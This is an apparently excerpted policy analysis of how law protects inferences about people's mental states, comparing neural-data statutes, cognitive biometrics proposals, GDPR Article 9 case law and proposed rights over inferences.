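The argument from control is strong. People can reread a message before sending it, cut what they would rather hide, or decide not to write it, and they can do none of this with their brain activity. But choosing their words does not let them control what others infer from them. When Wang, Taft and colleagues asked people which attributes a model could infer from short texts, their guesses were only slightly better than chance. The Facebook users whom Kosinski and colleagues studied probably did not think that a Like for Britney Spears would help a model guess their sexual orientation.

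People also lack control over some signals measured outside the nervous system, such as widening pupils and a faster heartbeat. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that such signals can support equally sensitive inferences about mental states, though with varying accuracy. Some neural signals, by contrast, are deliberate. A Meta wristband reads the nerve signals behind intended hand movements, and a person who moves a finger to scroll controls that signal about as well as she controls a mouse.

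Neural recordings might also reveal a thought that has left no trace in anything a person has written or done. A language model could not detect that an employee plans to resign if she behaves exactly as before, but her brain must represent the plan somehow. So far, though, most of the successes that Szoszkiewicz and Yuste cite involve things that people had expressed or that researchers had presented to them. One AI system generated recognisable versions of pictures from brain scans of people looking at them. Another recovered the content of stories that participants had heard. A third, trained on 175 hours of EEG, identified almost half of 512 spoken phrases, far better than the success rate of about 0.2% expected from random guessing. The highest accuracy, 97.5% for attempted speech in people with the paralysing disease ALS, came from implants, which require surgery and so already fall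 under medical regulation.

Recognition is a better example of something unexpressed. Magee and colleagues cite research in which EEG showed whether a person found a stimulus familiar. They also describe how researchers have obtained clues to PINs and bank details by pairing people's bodily responses with what they were looking at. A suspect shown a photograph of a crime scene might reveal in this way that he recognizes it, without saying anything. A chat log offers no close equivalent, because the user has to type something first.

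Decoding also improves with more data, so companies may eventually learn more from recordings they already hold. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that states should act on credible evidence of serious or irreversible harm before the science is certain. This is a fair reason to protect recordings before anyone knows everything they reveal. But a company can also reanalyse an old chat history with a better model, and the evidence that models can already recover diagnoses from chats is at least as good as the evidence for consumer headsets.

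The practical argument, that neural data is easy to recognise, holds up better. A firm knows whether it sells an EEG headset, and a regulator can find out by looking at the product. No comparable test separates text that reveals a mood from text that does not. The edges of the category are less clear. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that most of the 16 neurotechnology firms, from six countries, studied in an October 2026 OECD paper said they were unsure how to classify their data.

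The argument from freedom of thought is too broad to justify protecting brain data first. Others can also infer thoughts from diaries, search histories and messages to a chatbot. If thought is inviolable and its protection extends to everything from which others can infer it, these deserve protection too.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

Chile's 2021 amendment protects "cerebral activity and the information drawn from it". Its first important test involved Guido Girardi, a former senator who had tried an EEG headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv. The headset was marketed as tracking focus and mental state, and Emotiv kept his recordings for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Emotiv had kept them without proper consent and had violated his rights to privacy and to physical and psychological integrity. It ordered the company to delete the data. SmarterArticles'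 *The Last Privacy Frontier* describes this as the first known ruling of its kind.

The case shows the practical advantage of a source-based rule. The violation was keeping the recordings without proper consent, regardless of what they revealed about Girardi or whether anyone had used them against him. Under a rule that protects data only when it reveals something sensitive, the parties could have disputed what a few EEG traces from a consumer headset can show.

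The effect of the new constitutional wording is harder to judge. Magee and colleagues call the deletion a direct consequence of Chile's legislation, but many ordinary data protection laws would also prohibit a company from keeping a customer's data for research without valid consent, and the general right to privacy long predates the amendment.

For AI, the important words in the amendment are "the information drawn from it", which extend protection from the EEG trace to a stress score that software calculates from the trace. They do not naturally cover a stress score calculated from Girardi's emails, since that information comes from the emails. Arguing that the emails are covered because they are a product of cerebral activity would extend the amendment to everything else a person does on purpose.

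The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul followed Chile by approving a similar amendment in 2023, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report bills in Ecuador, Colombia, Mexico and Uruguay.

### Four states, four definitions

By the middle of 2025, four US states had amended existing privacy statutes to cover neural data. Victory (2025), in *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, compares these laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. One difference is how they treat the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) and the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect these to the rest of the body).

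| State | What counts | Main limits | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity that a device can process | Applies only if someone uses the data, or intends to use it, for identification | August 2024 |
| California | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity | Excludes information inferred from non-neural information; extra protection applies only if a business uses the data to infer characteristics | January 2025 |
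| Montana | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity, data that neurotechnology captures, and data associated with neural activity | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate; applies only to organisations that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data | October 2025 |
| Connecticut | Measurements of central nervous activity | Excludes peripheral nerves | July 2026 |

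These differences affect even the simplest case, a company that infers a customer's mood from an EEG headband. California and Connecticut would treat the recordings as sensitive. Colorado probably would not, because the company is not trying to identify anyone. Colorado's bill originally defined biological data more broadly, but lobbying narrowed the definition, according to Magee and colleagues. In Montana the recordings fit the definition, but the law may not cover the company if it has nothing to do with genetics. Victory suggests that the legislature may have accidentally carried over the list of regulated organisations when it added neurotechnology data to a genetic privacy act.

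Colorado's condition means the law covers almost nothing for now, because companies do not currently use neural data to identify people, according to Victory. They might in future. Tech Policy Press' *Brain Privacy Rights Are Not Enough* warns that someone could identify the person behind an anonymous brain recording by processing it together with face photos from social media. Even then, a law about identification would do little to protect customers from a company that already knows their names and wants to learn their feelings.

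In August 2026, California's legislature also passed AB 1883, which prohibits employers from using AI-based surveillance tools to collect neural data or to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state, with penalties of up to $500 per violation from January 2027. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of neural data. The quoted words refer to the central and peripheral nervous systems, as the consumer law does, but contain no exclusion for inferred information. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a ban on using AI to predict workers' emotional states from biometric data, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). This appears to be AB 1883, although the report does not mention neural data.

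Unlike the four earlier laws, the bill regulates both a data source and an inference, so an employer who gives up headbands cannot simply switch to AI that infers emotions from faces.

### What California's exclusion leaves out

California's consumer law defines neural data as information "generated by measuring the activity of a consumer's central or peripheral nervous system" and excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Without such an exclusion, a law covering everything the nervous system produces could make every keystroke sensitive, because typing depends on signals that travel from the brain to the hands. Victory calls such a rule potentially unworkable.

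But the exclusion also leaves out most of the data that AI companies have in bulk. If software infers from someone's messages, purchases, face or tone of voice that she is depressed, the inference is not neural data, even if a headset would have produced the same one. Victory objects that an emotional state inferred from heart rate, breathing, perspiration and speech is functionally no different from one detected directly from the nerves, and may be more revealing.

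Neural and nonneural data are hard to separate even within the body. A smartwatch that measures the pulse with a light sensor detects blood flow, which sounds nonneural, although nerves help regulate the heart. But functional MRI also detects blood flow, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste count it as an indirect measurement of neural activity. On a strict reading of California's statute, a sentence that researchers decode from an MRI scan is also "inferred from nonneural information". A court would probably reject that reading, but it would then have to explain why the statute treats blood flow in the brain differently from blood flow in the wrist.

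The statute does not expressly mention inferences from neural data. If a headband's software turns an EEG trace into a "low mood" score, the score probably still counts as information generated by measuring the nervous system. The omission could matter to companies, because the firms in the OECD study treated inferences as a separate type of data from physiological measurements, non-physiological data, and ancillary data (such as details about the device). Jared Genser, outside counsel to the Neurorights Foundation, told LaCasse that he would protect both neural data and inferences drawn from it.

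Under another condition in California's law, sensitive information gets extra protection only when a business collects or uses it to infer characteristics about a consumer. A headband that only lets its wearer steer a video game would therefore not trigger the stricter rules, but one that scores the wearer's mood would. If the legislature had kept only this condition, and not also defined neural data by its source, the law would also have covered a chatbot company that profiles its users' moods.

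### Cognitive biometric data

Magee and colleagues propose the main fix, a category called cognitive biometric data. They want legislators to add it to existing definitions of sensitive data. The category covers neural data and "other biometric and biosensor data," such as heart rate and eye tracking, that someone could process to infer mental states, so a court would not have to decide whether a sensor measures nerves or blood. Companies would have to get explicit consent, limit what they collect and for what purposes, let people see, correct and delete their data, and keep it secure.

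They would go further and have devices, by default, process raw signals locally or encrypt them so that the company cannot read them. Some products already limit what they collect. Apple's Vision Pro headset, for example, tracks the wearer's eyes but collects data only on what she selects, not on everything she looks at.

The proposal deliberately leaves out plain writing. The paper's introduction does name social media interactions as a source of risk to mental privacy, alongside facial expressions and heart rate variability, and it says that cognitive biometrics include "behavioral data". But the definition requires biometric or biosensor data, and the paper describes biosensors as devices that monitor the body's physiological functions, so the words of a message don't qualify. Magee and colleagues considered the wider term "mental data", which would include messages, but preferred their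 own because requiring data to come from a sensor gives "a clearer and more actionable legal standard".

The speed and rhythm of someone's keystrokes are measurements of bodily behaviour, and some security systems already use them to recognise users. The proposal could therefore protect the pauses in a message but not its words, although a reader can learn far more about the writer's mood from a sentence like "I can't face Monday" than from the pauses.

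This leaves the proposal open to an objection that Magee and colleagues raise against Colorado's law. They complain that the legislature's reason for protecting neural data, that it can reveal mental states, applies equally well to eye tracking, which the law leaves out. The same reasoning covers text, which their own proposal leaves out. Their best defence is that any law has to exclude some data, and that companies can follow a limit based on whether a sensor collected the data. They also answer the opposite objection, that cognitive biometric data is already too broad a category. They reply that laws on biometric identification face similar ambiguities, and that regulators could publish guidance on types of data that do not clearly allow inferences about mental states.

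### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's first draft, which Farahany and Ienca helped to write, used the term "cognitive biometric data". In January 2026, the Canadian, German and British commissions for UNESCO published a summary of the final Recommendation, and the summary's wording is broader. According to UNESCO, the Recommendation covers direct and indirect neural data and "non-neural data that can be used to infer mental ...". Taken literally, the quoted phrase includes messages and shopping records.

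The context suggests a narrower meaning. All three examples of such data (eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance) are signals from the body, the subject throughout is neurotechnology, and the summary does not mention writing. A government could cite the Recommendation in support of protecting people from inferences based on chat logs, but it could also reasonably say it had followed the Recommendation if it protected only sensor data.

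The breadth of this phrase matters most at work. Under the Recommendation, governments should stop employers from collecting or using data that allows mental-state inferences for any purpose workers have not agreed to, and from sharing it outside the business without the workers' explicit approval. If the phrase covers writing, an employer could not search staff emails for signs that someone plans to resign unless the staff had agreed. The provisions on manipulative recommender systems and nudging are narrower. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* describes them as concerning neural data, so they would not apply to a shopping site that inferred from a customer's searches that she was lonely and chose its recommendations accordingly.

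The Recommendation depends on governments to turn it into law, and it relies heavily on consent. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) questions whether consent is enough when a system produces probabilistic inferences about mental states that people may not fully understand or control. This problem is at least as serious for sensor data as for text. Someone who agrees to share her heart rate may not know what a company can infer from six months of readings.

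### The four routes under each definition

In the first section's example, a company learns that a woman is in a low mood and intends to resign. It could learn this with equal accuracy from a headband, a smartwatch, shopping records or messages to a chatbot. The table applies California's definition of neural data and the cognitive biometrics proposal to each source.

| Route | Neural data in California? | Cognitive biometric data? |
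|---|---|---|
| EEG headband | Yes | Yes |
| Smartwatch | Probably not | Yes |
| Shopping records | No | No |
| Chatbot messages | No | No for the words; perhaps for typing rhythm |

California's extra protection applies because the company used the headband to infer something about her. It mainly gives her a right to limit how the business uses her sensitive information, which is of little help if she does not know that the headband is scoring her mood. The other routes might still fall under a different category of sensitive information, although no category covers her plan to resign. A purchase of sleeping tablets could count as health information if the company analyses it to learn about her health. California also lists the contents of communications, but it excludes messages whose intended recipient is the business itself, as a chatbot company normally would be.

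The cognitive biometrics proposal would require the company to get her explicit consent before analysing her heart rate and sleep for signs of low mood. It would not cover the smaller grocery bill, the smart jacket or the requests for quick recipes. If she refused, the company could use her shopping history instead.

Whether that matters outside the example depends on how well models can infer mental states from text and purchases instead of sensor data. If they can seldom detect a mood or plan that a person hasn't expressed, a rule about sensors protects people from the more serious threat. The same rule will protect people less each year if models become good at detecting these states from other data.

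### Necessary, insufficient or superfluous

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Daniel Solove (2026) accepts that the law needs to protect neural data but argues that this is "far from sufficient" for privacy of the mind. He criticises many definitions of neural data for covering only the central nervous system. Of the four state laws above, this is true only of Connecticut's, and a legislature could correct it by adding two words. His broader criticism is much harder to address. Companies can now learn a great deal about mental activity from data unrelated to nerves, so he thinks the law must radically rethink how it regulates the collection and processing of personal data in general. Adding to the list of sensitive data would not be enough, because AI can infer sensitive facts from combinations of ordinary ones, and Solove considers it nearly impossible to decide which data belongs on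 the list.

Some critics would not base the rules on the data's source at all. In *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (The Transmitter, 2026), Muñoz argues for laws based on use, partly to spare basic research. The OECD's analysts also doubt that one approach can work for every kind of neurotechnology, and recommend rules that account for context, purpose and risk.

Others consider neural data laws unnecessary. The privacy lawyer Lothar Determann argues that existing law already covers such data, and his argument has considerable merit. The GDPR protects neural data as personal data, and even Szoszkiewicz and Yuste say that its standards have so far made separate European legislation unnecessary. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive uses of neural data, and its Health Breach Notification Rule is likely to apply to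 some collection of it, according to Antonopoulos in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*. Regulators can also explain how existing law applies. The UK's Information Commission plans to consult on guidance about neurodata in early 2027.

Defenders can reply that existing laws protect this data less than they appear to. The FTC judges unfair and deceptive practices case by case and cannot directly regulate medical devices, as Antonopoulos also notes. Under the GDPR, a brain recording that reveals an emotion but nothing about health or another listed category may get only ordinary protection. Magee and colleagues add that general data protection laws often let a company reuse data for a compatible purpose without asking again, while the rules for sensitive data are stricter. There is also an enforcement gap. The 16 firms in the OECD study reported dealing with medical device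 regulators, but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities, which Genser found the most interesting result in the paper. A statute that names neural data at least makes it difficult for a headset company to assume that privacy law doesn't apply to it.

They reply to Solove that a partial rule is still worth having. Genser speaks of "starting by" protecting neural data, and Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that legislative efforts to do so around the world have passed unanimously or almost unanimously. That may be partly because few companies sell brain sensors. A rule covering all data that reveals a mood would affect most advertisers and online shops and meet much more resistance. But legislators may pass the easy law and consider the problem solved. Victory warns that singling out the nervous system encourages exaggerated beliefs about what neurotechnology can do, when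 someone's browsing history may offer similar clues to her thoughts.

Szoszkiewicz and Yuste mention the simpler option of treating all neurotechnology as medical devices so that medical rules protect all neural data. In the United States, this approach would be limited because HIPAA's protections depend on who holds the information, and classifying a company's headband as a medical device does not make the company a healthcare provider.

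Future state laws may be more uniform. Farahany chairs a study committee on mental privacy at the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the states, and is leading its work on a proposal for regulating neural privacy, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*. She is also a reporter, or drafter, for a joint US and European project on principles for governing biometrics, according to The ALI Adviser's *Privacy of the Mind with Nita Farahany and Daniel Solove*. Since she co-wrote the cognitive biometrics proposal, a model statute could well cover data from watches and eye trackers. Covering text would be a much bigger step, because the drafters would have to drop the requirement that data come from a sensor, which makes the category easy to apply.

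## Protecting whatever data reveals

Rules about brain sensors don't cover a mood that a company infers from messages or purchases. A content-based rule instead treats data as sensitive whenever someone can deduce a protected fact from it, whether the data came from a headband or a shopping basket. The leading example is Article 9 of the GDPR, which the EU's highest court has interpreted very broadly. But such a rule needs a list of protected facts, and the GDPR's list includes illness and political opinions but not sadness, anger or a plan to resign.

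### Article 9's ban and its exceptions

Article 9's first paragraph bans processing every type of data on its list. The wording, which Bird & Bird's *What is in a name* reproduces, varies between types in a way that later mattered in court. The ban covers data "revealing" ethnicity, politics, beliefs or union membership, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation.

The second paragraph lifts the ban in ten situations. Besides explicit consent, these include duties under employment law, emergencies in which a person cannot consent, legal claims, medical care, research, and important public interests that a statute specifies. Another exception, which the Court of Justice interprets narrowly, applies to facts that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned at a public event that he is gay, and in October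 2024 the Court held that this did not allow Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising.

An organisation that relies on an exception must also have one of the legal grounds that Article 6 requires for any personal data. Companies often choose "legitimate interests", which allows processing without consent unless the person's interests outweigh the company's. Article 9 has no such exception. An online shop may therefore be able to analyse purchases for its own marketing until a customer objects, but if those purchases count as health data, it will normally have to ask for her consent first.

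### Three judgments on indirect revelation

The broad interpretation comes mainly from *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU. OT ran a Lithuanian organisation that received public money, so the law required him to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner. It also required the state's ethics commission to publish much of the declaration online. OT never filed one, and he went to court to challenge the commission's finding that he had broken the law.

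According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court accepted that publishing some information about officials and their partners' activities could help prevent corruption, but considered publishing the partner's name online unnecessary for that purpose. It then had to decide whether the name was sensitive data. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that a name is not inherently sensitive. But if a man declares that his partner is called Jonas, any reader can deduce something about his sexual orientation. The Court held that "reveal" includes what a reader learns through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing".

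The Court held that Article 9 covers data that indirectly discloses someone's sexual orientation, though it acknowledged that the article's phrase for this category, data "concerning" sexual orientation, might suggest a more direct link than "revealing". A narrower reading would have given extra protection to data that indirectly disclosed someone's religion but not to data that indirectly disclosed their sexual orientation, and the Court saw no reason to protect some categories less than others. It also relied on the purpose of Article 9, which is to give people more protection where processing could seriously interfere with their private lives. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* reads the judgment as applying to every category in Article 9.

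In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court applied this approach to online tracking. Germany's competition authority had ordered Facebook to stop requiring users to let it combine their account data with data about their activity elsewhere. Facebook collected much of this data through "Like" buttons and other tools embedded in outside websites. The German court that referred the case asked about visits to gay dating sites, political parties' websites and health websites. The Court of Justice answered that collecting data on such visits and linking it to an account counts as processing sensitive data if it allows someone to learn a protected fact. It left the German court to decide whether Facebook's data did so.

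The Court added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company wants it. A heterosexual man who visits a gay dating site to help a friend write a profile therefore has the same protection as the friend. The Court also said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies.

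*Lindenapotheke* (2024) is the closest of the three cases to ordinary shopping. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon's marketplace, and a competitor sued to stop him until he obtained customers' consent. HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops* lists the data as the customer's name, the delivery address and the details needed to identify the medicine. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2024), the Court's independent adviser had argued that this was not health data. Someone who orders painkillers may be in pain, but she may also be stocking a cupboard or shopping for her father.

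Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* reports that the Court disagreed. An order links an identifiable person to a medicine, and so to the complaints it treats, and the Court found it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer. According to datenrecht.ch, which quotes the Court, non-prescription medicines were included because leaving them out would be inconsistent with the GDPR's aim of a high level of protection. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* takes the judgment to require a link "of sufficient certainty" that permits conclusions about a person's health.

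In all three cases, an ordinary reader could draw the inference from a single item, such as a partner's name or a box of tablets. The Court has not yet ruled on inferences like those in the Facebook Likes study, in which a model predicted sexual orientation from hundreds of weak signals that no reader would notice. The Court's wording seems broad enough to cover them, although critics object that almost all data would then be sensitive.

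### The British test of intention

The UK kept Article 9 when it left the EU, but British courts do not have to follow judgments the Court of Justice has given since the end of 2020. The UK's data protection regulator also takes a different approach to inferences. Under its guidance, the test is whether an organisation is deliberately inferring something on the list, or intends to treat people differently because of such an inference. The regulator has also given weight to how certain an inference is, but a deliberate guess can count even if it is unreliable.

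The guidance uses surnames as an example. Many surnames suggest an ethnic origin or a religion. A company that picks out certain surnames to advertise to people of one religion is processing sensitive data, but a company that merely keeps a list of customers' names is not.

This test is easier to follow than the EU's, because an organisation usually knows what it is trying to find out. It also spares a company from treating its whole customer list as religious data. But intention is a poor guide to harm. Lithuania's ethics commission was not trying to find out anyone's sexual orientation, but its website would still have disclosed it to any neighbour or employer who looked. A company may also collect data for reasons unrelated to health and then sell it to another company that searches it for signs of illness. Under the British test, the data becomes sensitive only once the second company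 has it, and by then the person it describes may not know that either company has it.

Intention is even harder to judge with general-purpose chatbots. Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT's saved memory tended to turn passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits. OpenAI clearly intended the system to remember useful facts about its users, but whether that amounts to intending to infer their health is debatable.

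### What the Digital Omnibus would change

A draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, leaked in early November 2025, would have reversed much of *OT*. For most of the types of data listed in Article 9, the draft would have limited protection to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. Genetic and biometric data would have kept their existing protection. According to the draft, most listed types of data pose no comparable risk when someone can learn the sensitive fact only by comparing or combining other information. The limit would also have helped AI developers, who can remove explicit statements about illness from their training data more easily than they can remove every clue to it.

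The weakness of this explanation is that harm depends on what someone learns. An employer who deduces a pregnancy from a shopping list can discriminate just as effectively as one who reads about it in a medical file. The limit would also have favoured people who disclose a condition over those who try to hide it. A message saying "I have depression" would have kept its extra protection, while messages from someone who avoided the subject would have lost it.

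Privacy and digital rights groups objected, including European Digital Rights and noyb, which Schrems founded. Trade unions and consumer organisations also attacked the wider package, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). The Commission left the "directly reveals" limit out of the proposal it published on 19 November 2025.

The published proposal instead added an exception for AI. According to a later note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, it applies when a developer does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains anyway. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, the Council announced the governments' own negotiating position, which keeps a narrow form of this exception. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally, not because a company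 collected it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. White reports that the position also allows some use of sensitive data for biometric verification. Neither Cornelißen nor White describes any change to the list of protected facts or to the word "revealing".

An earlier draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives more detail on how the exception might work. Developers would first have to try to keep sensitive data out, for instance by filtering it during collection. They could not use the exception for sensitive data that people supply to a system already in use, such as an illness someone mentions to a chatbot. They also could not use it if their purpose required sensitive data, which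 would rule out a product designed to detect depression.

The AI exception brings the EU somewhat closer to the British approach. Under *OT*, a clue to someone's illness would still be health data, but a developer who had not wanted it would have a defence. It is unclear how far that defence extends. More than a fifth of the ChatGPT conversations that Zaman and Hoque examined contained personal health data. A developer who trains a model on similar conversations knows in advance that it will collect a lot of health data, so a regulator could reasonably refuse to call it incidental.

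The more important change for moods and intentions is outside Article 9, in a new Article 88bis, which would state that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that this would make almost any use of personal data lawful as long as it happened "in the context of AI". Cornelißen sees a milder change, noting that many developers already rely on legitimate interests, that they would still have to weigh people's interests against their own, and that people could still object. On either reading, a company could more easily defend using AI to infer moods that reveal nothing on the Article 9 list.

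None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, though the German objections that Rudl and Cornelißen report are mainly about cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can then start negotiating with the Council and the Commission.

### Washington's My Health My Data Act

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, adopted in 2023, is a content-based rule for health alone. It protects information that identifies a consumer's past, present or future physical or mental health, and is aimed at the many apps and shops that HIPAA does not cover. A company needs consent to collect such data for anything beyond the product or service the consumer asked for, and a separate signed authorisation to sell it. Consumers can sue companies that break these rules.

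The Act expressly includes health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", and lists algorithms and machine learning among the ways of deriving it. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigns shoppers a pregnancy score based on what they buy, much as Target reportedly did. The score is health data even though it is derived from ordinary purchases such as lotion and vitamins.

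However, inferred information counts only if a company processes it to associate or identify a consumer with a health condition. According to the guidance, a shop that sells the same lotion without calculating a score has no health data. On inferences, Washington is therefore closer to the British regulator than to the Court of Justice, which would ask what the shopping records could reveal to anyone who analysed them. The Act also excludes people acting as employees, so it does not restrict an employer who looks for signs of depression in staff emails. Nor does it protect plans, personality traits or feelings that indicate nothing about a person's health.

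### Mental states that are not on the list

The Court of Justice can broaden what counts as revealing a protected fact, but it cannot add new kinds of facts to the protected list. After *OT*, a partner's name can be as sensitive as a statement about sexual orientation. Emotions are not on the list, so a statement such as "I am furious with my manager" still gets only ordinary protection, even though it reveals an emotion directly.

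Some mental states qualify for protection because of what they are about. An intention to vote for the Greens reveals a political opinion, and an intention to convert to Islam reveals a religious belief. Even a bodily reaction might qualify. If a headset records that its wearer's pulse rises with pleasure at every speech by one party's leader, the recording may reveal the wearer's politics. An intention to resign, a fear of flying or a crush on a colleague usually reveals nothing of this kind, although a crush may reveal the person's sexual orientation.

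Personality scores can also be hard to classify. A high score for conscientiousness reveals nothing about any listed category, but a high score for neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, might. People with high neuroticism scores are more likely to develop depression, and a company could use the score to estimate that risk.

People keep their ordinary GDPR rights over these unlisted facts. A company must have a legal ground for inferring them, tell people why it uses their data, and collect no more than it needs. It must also respect their rights to see the data and object to its use. But people lose the presumption in their favour. A company that can justify its interest may infer first, and it is then largely up to the person to find out and complain.

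Adding "emotions" to Article 9 would make nearly every personal email sensitive data, because the Court treats data as sensitive whenever someone can deduce a listed fact from it. A recording of a call to a bank would also be sensitive, since anyone can hear whether the customer is annoyed. A firm could not store a complaint without finding an exception. A legislature that wanted to protect emotions would probably have to borrow from the British approach and protect only those that an organisation deliberately infers or records.

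The UK could try this more easily than the EU, because its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government add new types of sensitive data by regulation. The EU would have to amend the GDPR.

### When low mood becomes health data

Emotions are not on the list, so the protection of a low mood depends on whether it reveals something about the person's health. The GDPR does not require a diagnosis. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the directive that the GDPR replaced, a Swedish church volunteer had written on her website that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court of Justice held that this was health data and that the term should be interpreted widely to cover all aspects of physical and mental health. The GDPR's preamble also includes disease risk and a person's "physiological or biomedical state".

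The EU's data protection authorities gave more specific advice on apps and devices in 2015, also under the old directive. They said raw sensor readings become health data when someone can use them, alone or combined with other data, to draw conclusions about a person's health or health risks. They also treated those conclusions as health data, whether or not they were accurate.

On these standards, "risk of depression: high" is clearly health data, even if the model that produced it is poor. "Sad this evening, her team lost" is almost certainly not. An entry that reads "low mood, 14 days" falls between the two, but it probably qualifies because it describes someone's mental health over a period that clinicians consider significant, and an insurer or employer would understand it that way.

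There are two serious objections to this view. The first is that it seems wrong to classify grief as a medical matter, because two weeks of sadness after a bereavement is a normal part of life. But grief does affect a person's mental health, and the GDPR protects information about good health as well as bad, so calling a record of it health data does not imply that the person is ill. The second objection is practical. A mood-tracking app may hold fourteen daily entries, none of which reveals anything about health on its own. If they do together, the data has become sensitive just because the company kept it. A company could deal with this by asking for explicit consent at the start, which is easy for a mood-tracking app but much harder for a supermarket.

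### The four routes under Article 9

In the first section's example, a company uses one of four routes to infer a woman's low mood and her plan to leave her job. The data it starts with and the conclusions it reaches can have different status under Article 9. The table covers the starting data, before anyone infers a low mood.

| Route | Is the starting data health data? |
|---|---|
| EEG headband | Probably, because the recordings describe a physiological state and may support conclusions about mental health |
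| Smartwatch | Probably, once the company can combine weeks of heart rate and sleep data |
| Shopping records | Yes for an online order of pharmacy-only sleeping tablets; doubtful for the groceries and the jacket |
| Chatbot messages | Doubtful, because she asks only for recipes and help with her notes |

If a company obtains her shopping history as a single file and cannot separate the items when it collects them, the sleeping tablets would bring the whole file under the ban because of the Court's rule on mixed data. A shop that records each item separately could avoid this by leaving out the tablets.

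If the company's conclusion that she has been low for two weeks is health data, it is health data in all four cases, however the company reached it. That holds even if the company is wrong and she has merely been on a diet and working late. This is the main advantage of a content-based rule over California's definition of neural data, which covers only data from the headband. The company would need an exception both to draw the conclusion and to pass it on. Her explicit consent to a concentration exercise would not cover a report to her employer. The employer could not easily rely on consent either, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer's requests. The exception for occupational medicine requires a professional bound by secrecy, such as a company doctor, and does not let a manager read the result.

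Her intention to leave gets extra protection only if it reveals something else, for example that she is leaving because of an illness or to work for a political party whose views she shares. Otherwise the company needs only an ordinary legal ground to disclose it. It might not have one, since few people would expect a shop or a chatbot company to warn their employer that they are about to resign, and they have a strong interest in preventing this. But a court would have to balance the interests on the facts, and the company could argue for disclosure. If the company stored her mood and her plan in separate columns of a spreadsheet, Article 9 would protect the mood column, but an employer worried about resignations could ask for just the column containing her plan.

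## Giving people rights over inferences

Under Article 9 of the GDPR, a company's note that a woman is in a low mood probably gets extra protection, while its note that she plans to resign usually does not. A law could avoid this difference by giving people rights over anything a company infers about them, whatever the inference concerns and whatever data it came from. People could ask what the company has inferred, challenge an inference and sometimes have it deleted. The best-known proposal would also make companies justify some inferences in advance. European and Californian law already contain parts of this approach, but both have gaps.

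### The right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the Oxford Internet Institute, proposed giving people rights over inferences in a 2019 paper, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argue that European law gives people some control over the data companies collect but very little over how companies evaluate them. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because people have weaker rights over them than over data they supplied themselves.

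The proposed right covers "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades someone's privacy or damages their reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is a hard-to-verify prediction or opinion used for an important decision, such as whether to grant a loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt considered requiring both conditions but thought this might set the threshold too high.

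Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain:

- why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference;
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal, an employer that wanted to predict resignations from staff messages would have to say why it may search the messages, what it will do with the predictions, and how often they are right. It could run a trial first, since it could not otherwise measure reliability. The harm to privacy would have to be proportionate to the benefit, and Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want companies to judge this alone. At a minimum, a company would disclose what it infers, whether it relies on proxies for sensitive attributes, and any counterintuitive links, such as one between how someone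 clicks and their creditworthiness.

A German provision on credit scoring is a precedent. From 2010, it required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and prohibited predictions based solely on a person's address. Companies that used a person's address at all had to tell that person. The provision is no longer in force.

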